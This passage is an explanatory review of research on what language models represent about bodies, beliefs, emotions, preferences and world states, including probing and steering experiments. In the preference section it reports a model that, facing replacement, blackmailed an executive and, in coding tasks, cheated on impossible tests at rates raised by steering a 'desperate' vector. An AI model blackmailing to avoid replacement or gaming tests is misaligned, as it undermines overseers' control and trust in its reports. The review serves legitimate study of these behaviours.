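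Some of the structure in the models' answers concerns the body. GPT-4's judgements grouped consonants by where in the vocal tract a speaker produces them. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them, but they could have learned both patterns from books on phonetics and music.

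GPT-4 was the only one of the three models also trained on images. It beat the average of the other two by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. If images had caused this advantage, it should have been largest for colour. Marjieh and colleagues attribute it to richer training on text.

### Rating words by sense and body part

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words. People had rated how much they experience what each word names through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. They had also rated more general qualities, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad. The researchers tested two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two that had also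 learned from images, GPT-4 and Gemini. Their first prompts produced replies saying the model had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

The models agreed with people best on the general qualities. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for good or bad, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations of 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 for actions of the foot and leg. Xu and colleagues also compared how words relate to one another in the ratings. By this measure, the two OpenAI models matched people much worse on movement than on the senses, while the Google models did about equally poorly on both. The researchers suggest that people write about movements less often, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

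They also compared how well each model agrees with individual people to how well people agree with one another. The table shows how far the model's agreement falls short of people's, in standard deviations. At zero, a model agrees with a person as well as another person would, and below zero it agrees better.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text, images and video) |
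|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Vision | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.03 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 3.46 | 0.11 | 4.06 |
| Actions of the hand and arm | 1.16 | 2.19 | −0.40 | 1.85 |
| Actions of the foot and leg | 1.11 | 2.28 | 0.18 | 2.16 |

By this measure, GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell further short on the senses than on movement, so their low correlations for movement may partly reflect disagreement among the human raters. The gap between general qualities and the body is well supported, but whether movement is the weakest point depends on the measure.

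Xu and colleagues think training on images helps, because GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings most closely related to vision. How closely a rating relates to vision accounts for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, which OpenAI has not fully disclosed. Gemini was trained on images and video, yet its results in the table are much closer to PaLM's than to GPT-4's. DeepSeek-V3, a later model without image input, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text could explain much of the improvement that the researchers attribute to vision.

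These ratings may also underestimate what a model represents. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its original ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08, worse than those of text-only GPT-3.5. After further training on human ratings of about 2,400 English words, the match between the model's arrangement of the English test words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

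Training on Dutch ratings raised the match in English to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for movement still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. Ratings for a few thousand words can hardly teach a model what bodies are like, so it had probably learned much of this already and needed training to express it as ratings. A simpler explanation for part of the gain in movement may be that people tend to handle the things they can touch, so a model that rates touch better will also rate hand movements better. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved.

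### Feelings that models rate but rarely mention

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models and found that how closely they match people also depends on the task. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including touch, movement and emotion, the best model's correlation with people was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. The models also listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and the researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. On this task the best model's correlation was only 0.37, compared with about 0.97 for people. The models mentioned feelings and internal states much less often than people did, and gave more verbal associations. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing.

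Chlapanis and colleagues think more training on text is unlikely to close this gap, because predicting words from their context encourages verbal associations. But people's lists are also text, and a model that predicted them well would reproduce their mixture of feelings and associations. Post-training may have taught chatbots to answer with definitions. A fairer test would give a base model some human participants' answers and let it continue the list.

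The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to examine two post-trained Gemma 3 models, which accept images. They found features whose activation correlated with people's ratings, mostly at 0.6 to 0.8. When they held a feature for internal states at a high value in the smaller model, answers about internal states became 9.4% more frequent. Doing the same with a feature for movement made sensory and motor answers 4.7% more frequent. These interventions show that the features influence what the model writes about, but not that it represents a body, because a feature can make words about movement more likely without encoding which limb moves or what it can reach.

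### Posture, body parts and pain

Studies that probe language models for anatomy or posture are hard to find, although some may exist under other headings. The closest evidence comes from work on objects in described scenes, where models' spatial representations were patchy. For a direct test based on the man with the box, researchers could train a probe to detect whether a character's hands are free, change that representation halfway through a story, and check whether the character still puts the box down before answering the phone.

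Work on where people feel emotions in the body would be another starting point. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025) explains that people's maps of these feelings may reflect metaphors, urges to move, or physical responses such as a faster heartbeat. A model could learn the metaphors from phrases like "cold feet" without representing anything about circulation. Its predictions would be more informative in cases where the metaphors and the physical responses differ.

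Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) studied this direction in post-trained Llama and Qwen models. When Ferrara added it to the activations during neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", at about the strength used in the original work, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions across all the directions and strengths tested contained words for physical pain.

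The direction affects what a model writes and some of the choices it makes, but it doesn't behave like a representation of a hurt body. A model that represented a character's sprained ankle should predict a limp, but adding this direction produced self-reproach. Its meaning also seems to vary by layer. Tagliabue and colleagues reported that it responds to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements support this in some early and middle layers but contradict it in the late ones.

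Representing pain is also different from being in pain. A novelist can work out how a character with toothache will chew without having toothache. With the direction still active at about the original strength, Ferrara asked the models whether anything about their state had changed. They named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. After a little training, the smaller models named it correctly every time on new tasks. Their correct answers do not show that they felt pain, because the training taught them to report which vector Ferrara had added. The low rate before training does not rule out pain either, so the experiments leave the question of sensation open.

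### What blind people learn from language

People blind from birth show how much language can convey about a missing sense. Blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Blind people can even share associations that seem to depend on seeing. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that early blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

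Blind people's knowledge has gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. The models that rated feelings well but seldom listed them similarly had information they rarely used unprompted.

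This comparison makes it plausible that a text-only model could learn the structure of colour, but it is much weaker evidence that one could learn about the rest of the body. Blind people can hold an apple while someone tells them it is red, and they can ask questions about it. They also know touch, effort and hunger at first hand, so they need language to fill in only one sense. Text-only models have no senses to start from, and they need far more language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

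### A model of bodies, or a record of what people say about them

The results so far could mean that models learn a partial but usable model of bodies from text, or that they repeat what people say about bodies. *Language writ large* is closer to the second view. It argues that language models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that connects people's words to things, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints within language. But those constraints may partly reflect how bodies work, in which case a model that learned them would also have learned something about bodies, just as counts of word pairs contain information about the seasons.

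Comparisons with human ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that only predicted people's answers would match the ratings equally well. Xu and colleagues asked for such a prediction by wording their question about "human beings". GPT-4's grouping of consonants and the improvement in movement ratings after training on the senses suggest that models connect facts about the body to one another, but written descriptions of speech and everyday objects could have supplied the same connections.

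Interventions could distinguish a usable model of the body from a store of descriptions, but the existing ones changed which subjects or feelings a model wrote about and, in the case of the pain direction, some of its choices. None of these studies changed one represented fact about a body and checked whether its physical consequences changed too, as they did when researchers edited a model's representation of the Othello board. There is good evidence that text conveys much of how things look and sound to people, and that models learn this from text. It is still hard to rule out the simpler explanation that models repeat familiar descriptions of posture and of what an injured or tired body can do.

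## What models represent about beliefs and preferences

People write about beliefs and wishes far more explicitly than about posture. Novels, news reports and court rulings describe what people thought or wanted and what they did as a result, so a model that tracks beliefs and wishes can predict such text better.

To write a story about a thief who wrongly thinks a safe is empty, a chatbot's model needs to represent what the thief believes and wants. It also needs some idea of what the user wants, such as a story suitable for a child. Both are facts about people that affect the text, so representing them is part of modelling the world. If the user asks whether the chatbot would rather write stories or debug code, the answer expresses a preference that doesn't belong to anyone the text describes. Consistent answers to such questions show at most that the model, or the assistant character it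 writes as, has an internal scale of value.

### A character who is mistaken

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for representations of belief in two small post-trained models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about which milk the pitcher contains. They recorded each attention head's output at the last token and trained linear probes on these outputs to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

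In Mistral, linear probes could detect whether the statement was true from many attention heads. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting whether Noor believes the statement, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Separate cues in the text can't easily explain this, because the answer depends on the combination of whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. She believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she missed it. A linear probe given only those two facts separately could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if the cases are equally common. The best heads therefore seem to contain the result of combining them.

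For the interventions, Zhu and colleagues trained another probe to read both labels at once. They then pushed the heads' activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false" and asked the models what the character believes.

| Model and edit | Right when the character knows | Right when the character is mistaken | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 95% | 33% | 31% |
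| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, pushed towards a false belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no edit | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, pushed towards a false belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column matters most, because a model could do well on mistaken characters by treating every character as mistaken. After the edit, DeepSeek seems to have done roughly that. The share of stories in which it got exactly one version right rose from 46% to 61%, as we would expect if it more often gave the same answer to both. In Mistral, this share fell from 66% to 35%. The edit evidently helped Mistral use a distinction between the two versions that it already represented but mostly had not used.

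The same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do next from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction. However, a model can identify a character's belief and still fail to predict the resulting action. Without any edits, GPT-3.5 identified a mistaken character's belief in 69% of stories but predicted the action in only 19%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models now match people on many tests of inferring someone's state of mind, but that a model that makes the correct inference does not always act on it. The survey also reports that representations of a character's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while representations of the actual facts are fairly stable.

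### How a model looks up what a character believes

A probe can locate a belief without explaining how the model computed it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct computes what characters in a story believe, and reports similar results in two other post-trained models. Each story has two characters, two objects and two contents. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The task is to answer what Carla believes is in the cup.

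The model first labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance, so that Bob is the first character and Carla the second. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the vector at the word "coffee", next to a label that marks coffee as the second drink. When the question arrives, the model copies the same two labels to the last token. Attention then matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". Another attention step then uses this label to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. It resembles a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of data instead of the data.

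They tested this account by inserting activations from a second story into the first. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea" and its label is "first drink". If the last token already holds the name of the drink, inserting its vector from the second story should change the answer from "coffee" to "tea". If it holds only the label, the answer should become "beer", the first drink in the original story, even though that answers neither question correctly.

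| Activations taken from the other story | Layers where the edit works | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20 to 34 | Beer |
| The two drinks (from a story with the same drinks in reverse order) | 33 to 38 | Beer |
| Last token | 34 to 52 | Beer |
| Last token | After 56 | Tea |

Both predictions held, in different layers. The answer "beer" is especially informative because damage to the network or a leaked answer would be unlikely to produce it so consistently.

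The mechanism described so far only records who did what, but a question about Bob's beliefs also depends on what he saw. He didn't see Carla fill the cup, so the right answer is "unknown" unless the story says he can observe her. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which he can't and replaced the activations at the sentence about who can see whom with those from a story in which he can. The model then answered as if Bob knew what was in the cup. This worked in layers 10 to 23. From layer 31 onwards, editing only the question and answer tokens had the same effect, so a third lookback apparently moves the information from the sentence to the question between layers 23 and 31.

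Fixed associations between words can't explain this, since Carla has no lasting connection with coffee. The researchers suggest that training might produce such a system because a model reads a story before it is clear which details will be needed later, so it helps to store information with a label for finding it again. The same system would be useful for contracts, recipes and football reports, so dilution should matter much less than it does for Othello.

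The main tests used 80 stories of a fixed form, chosen because the model had answered questions about them correctly. In these stories a character either knows something or doesn't, and nobody believes anything false, although Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the kind of stories that Zhu and colleagues used. The models in both studies process only text, but all had gone through post-training. The experiments show that these models use the events of a story to compute what a character knows, but not that they keep track of many characters' beliefs over the length of a novel.

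### What the user feels and wants

Researchers have studied users' wishes much less than characters' beliefs. The closest earlier result is from Holmov and colleagues, who found that changing a user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused a request. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence about users' emotions, which are clues to what they want. In this study, the AI company Anthropic examined its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is post-trained and also accepts images.

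Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. They computed "emotion vectors" from the stories much as persona vectors are computed, using the average over all emotions as the baseline, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text. The vectors differ mainly in pleasantness and intensity, as people's ratings of emotions do. The researchers did not find this surprising and expected that simple word vectors might show a similar arrangement.

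The results from conversations are harder to explain by word associations. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later layers. The model had combined the dose with its context. But the user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger, not the user's feelings.

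To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers generated dialogues that varied the user's and the assistant's moods independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. The directions were almost the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the user and the assistant. The model therefore seems to represent its user the way it represents people in conversation generally, which fits the idea that it learned this from text.

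The model doesn't seem to keep a running record of anyone's mood, however. A probe trained to detect speakers' emotions, including hidden ones, did well on generated dialogues, but the natural passages that activated it most had little emotional content. When a text returned to a person mentioned earlier, that person's emotion became active again. The model may store emotions with the words that revealed them and look them up when needed, much as Llama looked up Carla's coffee.

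None of this shows that a model represents what its user is trying to achieve. Two equally frightened users may want opposite things, so a test would have to change the model's representation of the user's goal without changing its representation of the user's emotion.

### Fitting a scale of value to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues studied the preferences that models express in their answers. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They generally repeated each question ten times and asked it in both orders.

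They then fitted a utility model, which gives every outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) for how much that value fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. If a model's choices follow no common scale, no set of values will predict them well.

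The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The fitted values also predicted some behaviour outside the forced choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

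Linear probes could predict an outcome's fitted value from the model's activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted values did. A network that represents a value for each outcome separately could choose between two outcomes by comparing their values, without memorising pairs. But the experiment included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the models choose this way.

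Consistency alone is weak evidence of where the scale comes from. A program that always preferred whichever outcome came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle. A model that had learned how most people rate each outcome could answer just as consistently by reporting those ratings. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data, but their consistency tests can't distinguish a model's own scale from an accurate representation of other people's.

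The same method works for other people's preferences. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the fitted values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One set of weights can evidently produce different value scales for different people. This is much closer to world modelling than the model's answers on its own behalf, although the correlations don't measure whether the model chooses as the real politicians would.

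### Does the scale survive a change of wording?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned the related practice of giving models social science surveys to find out which culture's values they share. This practice depends on three assumptions: that the results reflect the model and not the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take up a culture's perspective. Khan and colleagues tested all three and concluded that the surveys have serious limitations and need systematic robustness checks. The work on utilities also depends on the first assumption.

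Mazeika and colleagues had made some checks of this kind. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The rankings remained highly correlated across these changes. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two post-trained models from the same developer.

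A high correlation over the whole list is also easier to get than stable answers to close comparisons. As with the map of the world, where differences between countries hid errors within them, the gap between an asteroid impact and a free kayak can dominate the result. The most widely discussed findings depend on much finer differences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve for the value of *N* lives in each country:

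*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If two countries have the same *a*, the numbers of lives with equal value have the ratio

*N*₁/*N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*)

The exchange rate therefore changes exponentially with even a small shift in *b*. These rates could change a great deal with the wording even if the overall ranking were robust.

Another difficulty is that a model with no clear favourite may choose "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They found that averaging over both orders made the fitted values better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. That makes indifference plausible, but a weak preference overwhelmed by a habit of choosing "A" would look the same. Adding a "no preference" option would help distinguish the two.

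### Changing what a model chooses

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried to read and change models' preferences. They had two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. They used choices among 6,000 tasks to fit a value for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activations at the end of the task description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the probe's training data, the correlations on that topic were still about 0.83 and 0.87.

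In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction, which they call a preference vector, to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the edit, the model chose the first task between 1% and 99% of the time, even when one task was harmful and the other was not. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Edits changed choices most at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read isn't necessarily where it has the most influence.

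The vector might still mark something simpler, such as harmless topics. To test this, the researchers had the model play an evil character and inserted replies that complied with either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic. Harmless replies scored 4.52 points higher on the vector by default, but harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher when the model played the evil character. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text still gave the harmless replies higher scores.

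The vector also applied to other characters' choices. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the predictions of a probe trained only on the assistant correlated with them at +0.24. That correlation is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation, but a vector that represented only the assistant's tastes should have done worse than chance. Editing along the vector had a much stronger effect, moving the share of choices in favour of the edited task from about 5% to 95% on average across six characters.

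The preference vector therefore seems to represent something like "what the current character would choose". If Andreas's account of how people produce text is right, such a variable would help a language model predict text. The characters' representations overlap only partly, since each probe did best on the character it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences common to all the characters, which might exist if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of it.

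The emotion vectors suggest a similar connection between understanding characters and making choices. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities from a list of 64, asked it to choose one from each pair, and computed a chess-style Elo score for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

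Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose that activity over a previously equal alternative about 77% of the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce that rate to about 15%. Across 35 such vectors, the size of the effect correlated strongly (0.85) with the vector's original correlation with preference. These edits were large, about half the typical size of the residual stream, compared with at most 6% in the experiments on Gemma. Still, the researchers had derived the vectors from stories about fictional people rather than from the assistant's choices.

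Much smaller edits also changed the model's behaviour, not just its stated preferences. In one test, an AI assistant at a company learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. In coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, varying the same vector moved the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The representations therefore affect the assistant's behaviour, but these results don't show which stage of training made the assistant respond to them.

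### Text or post-training?

Developers train chatbots to prefer some actions to others, so when a chatbot ranks helping people above defrauding them, the ranking may simply reflect what its developers rewarded. Most of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments used chat models, and Gilg and colleagues assume that post-training makes the helpful assistant the default character. High consistency in these models therefore doesn't show that predicting varied text produces consistent preferences.

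Further training can easily change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the choices that a simulated assembly of American citizens would make, using two passes through about 10,000 comparisons. The model's agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Since so little training had this effect, ordinary post-training could account for much of what the researchers measured in the other models.

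They also found that larger models' preferences are more alike, and suggested that overlapping training text causes this. But developers also post-train their models towards similar ideals of a helpful assistant, and larger models may learn those ideals better. Either explanation fits both the convergence and the increase in consistency with size.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help if researchers account for the base model's lack of a default character. When asked which of two outcomes it prefers, a base model may answer as a teenager one time and as a retired judge the next. Its answers could therefore be inconsistent even if it accurately represents what each of them wants. Researchers should specify who is answering, and look for a direction in the base model that predicts and changes the choices of many different people.

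If such a direction existed and controlled the assistant's choices after post-training, learning to predict text would have produced a general representation of what people want, and post-training would mainly have determined whose wants the model expresses. If base models ranked outcomes much as chatbots do even without a named person, the ranking would probably reflect what most writers value. If the direction appeared only after post-training, the preference experiments would provide almost no evidence about generalisation from text. The evidence on characters' beliefs would be less affected, because developers have little reason to train a chatbot specifically to remember which fictional character filled which cup.

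## Whether the internal models are coherent and put to use

Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama looks up a character's beliefs in short stories of a fixed form. Such a test can show that a model has a usable representation in those cases, but not that the representation stays consistent across all the cases a model of the situation should cover. The strongest remaining objection to world models is probably that a probe may accurately read a property from a network's activations even though the network has no consistent picture of the whole, or has one and doesn't use it.

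Some views fall between a complete world model and mere word statistics. One is that a language model learns many partial models and heuristics, which each work for some range of inputs and need not agree. Nanda's expectation that a world model would be one circuit among many fits this view, as do the "local" world models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe. A network that had learned the rules of a domain as a whole should follow them equally well in familiar and unfamiliar situations, whereas one that relies on partial models and heuristics should fail more often as situations become less familiar.

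### Directions from an impossible map

Most tests of a world model check whether a network's next token is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can do well on this test without a world model. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

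Differences between two states may only matter several moves later, so Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that use longer continuations. The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let *L*(*q*) be the set of continuations that are legal from state *q*, and *M*(*s*) the set that the network accepts after the sequence *s*. If *s*₁ leads to state *q*₁ and *s*₂ leads to *q*₂, a network that has fully learned the rules satisfies

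*M*(*s*₁) = *L*(*q*₁) and *M*(*s*₂) = *L*(*q*₂)

The first test, compression, uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. For example, two drivers who reach the same corner by different streets, on their way to the same address, have the same options from there. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both sequences. The second test, distinction, uses sequences that lead to different states. It measures recall, the share of the real differences between the states that the network reproduces, and precision, the share of the network's differences that are real.

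The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained only on driving directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
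|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks look excellent by the usual measures. Each network's share of legal turns rounds to 100%, though none was perfect. The first network also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination, but it treated two ways of reaching the same state alike only 10% of the time.

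Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, using real streets for as long as the directions allowed. The resulting map still contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

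To see whether the incoherence mattered in practice, the researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, like detours forced by a closed road, and checked whether the networks still reached the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
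| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Predicting efficient routes requires little knowledge of what lies off them, and the networks trained on such routes broke down after a few detours. The network trained on random walks failed half the compression tests and implied an impossible map, but it still reached 97% of its destinations when the researchers replaced half its turns. So an incoherent model can be useful well beyond the exact routes it learned from.

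The compression test is also strict, because a single false difference between two sequences counts as a failure. The results depend on how "accepting" a continuation is defined. Vafa and colleagues required every token to have a probability above 1%, although they also tried other rules. Their tests measure only outputs, so they can't distinguish a network that lost track of its position from one that represented the position correctly and chose the next turn by some other means.

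Vafa and three colleagues reported a similar gap in physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A network could predict planets' orbits well without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

### Local rules that add up to a board

Even Othello-GPT, the best evidence for a world model, turned out to be less systematic than its readable board suggested. In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Adam Karvonen and three co-authors conclude that the network learned many local rules for updating the board. One such rule might be that if Black has just played E3, and E4 holds a white disc and E5 a black one, then E4 is now black. A network could compute most boards by applying many of these rules at once, without any general procedure for flipping discs.

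The coherence tests complicate the sceptical reading of these heuristics. When Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello networks from 2022, the one trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction. It also played nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The championship network did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers began replacing moves. A network can therefore use local rules and still keep a consistent board, provided the rules together cover enough cases. The heuristics are evidence against the idea that the network discovered an elegant algorithm, but not against a world model in the modest sense.

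A set of local rules may still have gaps that ordinary games rarely reach. Finding them takes a deliberate search.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, carried out such a search in chess. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, on six collections of games, some played by people or chess engines and others made up of random legal moves. Half the networks were trained to predict the next token and half to predict all the legal moves at once. Some in each half were also trained to report the board. On test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

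An adversary then played White against each network. At every turn it considered each of its own legal moves *a* and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply *b*:

*a*\* = argmax over legal *a* of [ max over illegal *b* of *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*) ]

Here *s* is the game so far and *M* is the network's predicted probability. The adversary won if the network made even one illegal move. It won at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. Networks that learned next-token prediction from large collections of human or engine games did better, but only while the games stayed similar to their training games. The table covers one of these networks, trained on 16 million human games.

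| Opening | Illegal move against a random opponent | Illegal move against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 10.7% of games | about 38% |
| 10 random moves by each player | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 20 random moves by each player | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 30 random moves by each player | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The rules are the same in every row, so the middle position predicts this pattern. The adversary's results show only that gaps exist, since ordinary opponents don't search for them. The results against a random opponent are harder to dismiss, because that opponent isn't trying to cause errors. Some failures, however, have a more mundane cause, which is the length of the game. The training games were at most 150 moves long, and many of the networks suddenly became unreliable past that length, which wouldn't be expected if they represented only the board.

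Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether the networks use the board that a probe can read from their activations. They tested an adversary that chose moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. If the network relied on that board, confusing the probe should have led it to make illegal moves, but this adversary was sometimes less successful at causing them than letting the network play both sides. When the adversary succeeded against networks trained on the largest collections, the network's illegal move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases. In most cases, then, the board in the activations was accurate enough to rule out the move that the network made.

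Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of these models, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They read the board from the last layer, just before the network outputs its move, and by then it may have finished any computation that depends on the board. Karvonen's network, trained on the same collection of human games, represented the board most clearly three-quarters of the way through its layers, and its moves changed when he edited that representation. Both results could hold if the middle layers use the board and the last layer only retains a copy. Repeating the adversary's attack with probes on the middle layers would help settle this.

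### Structure that a prompt defines

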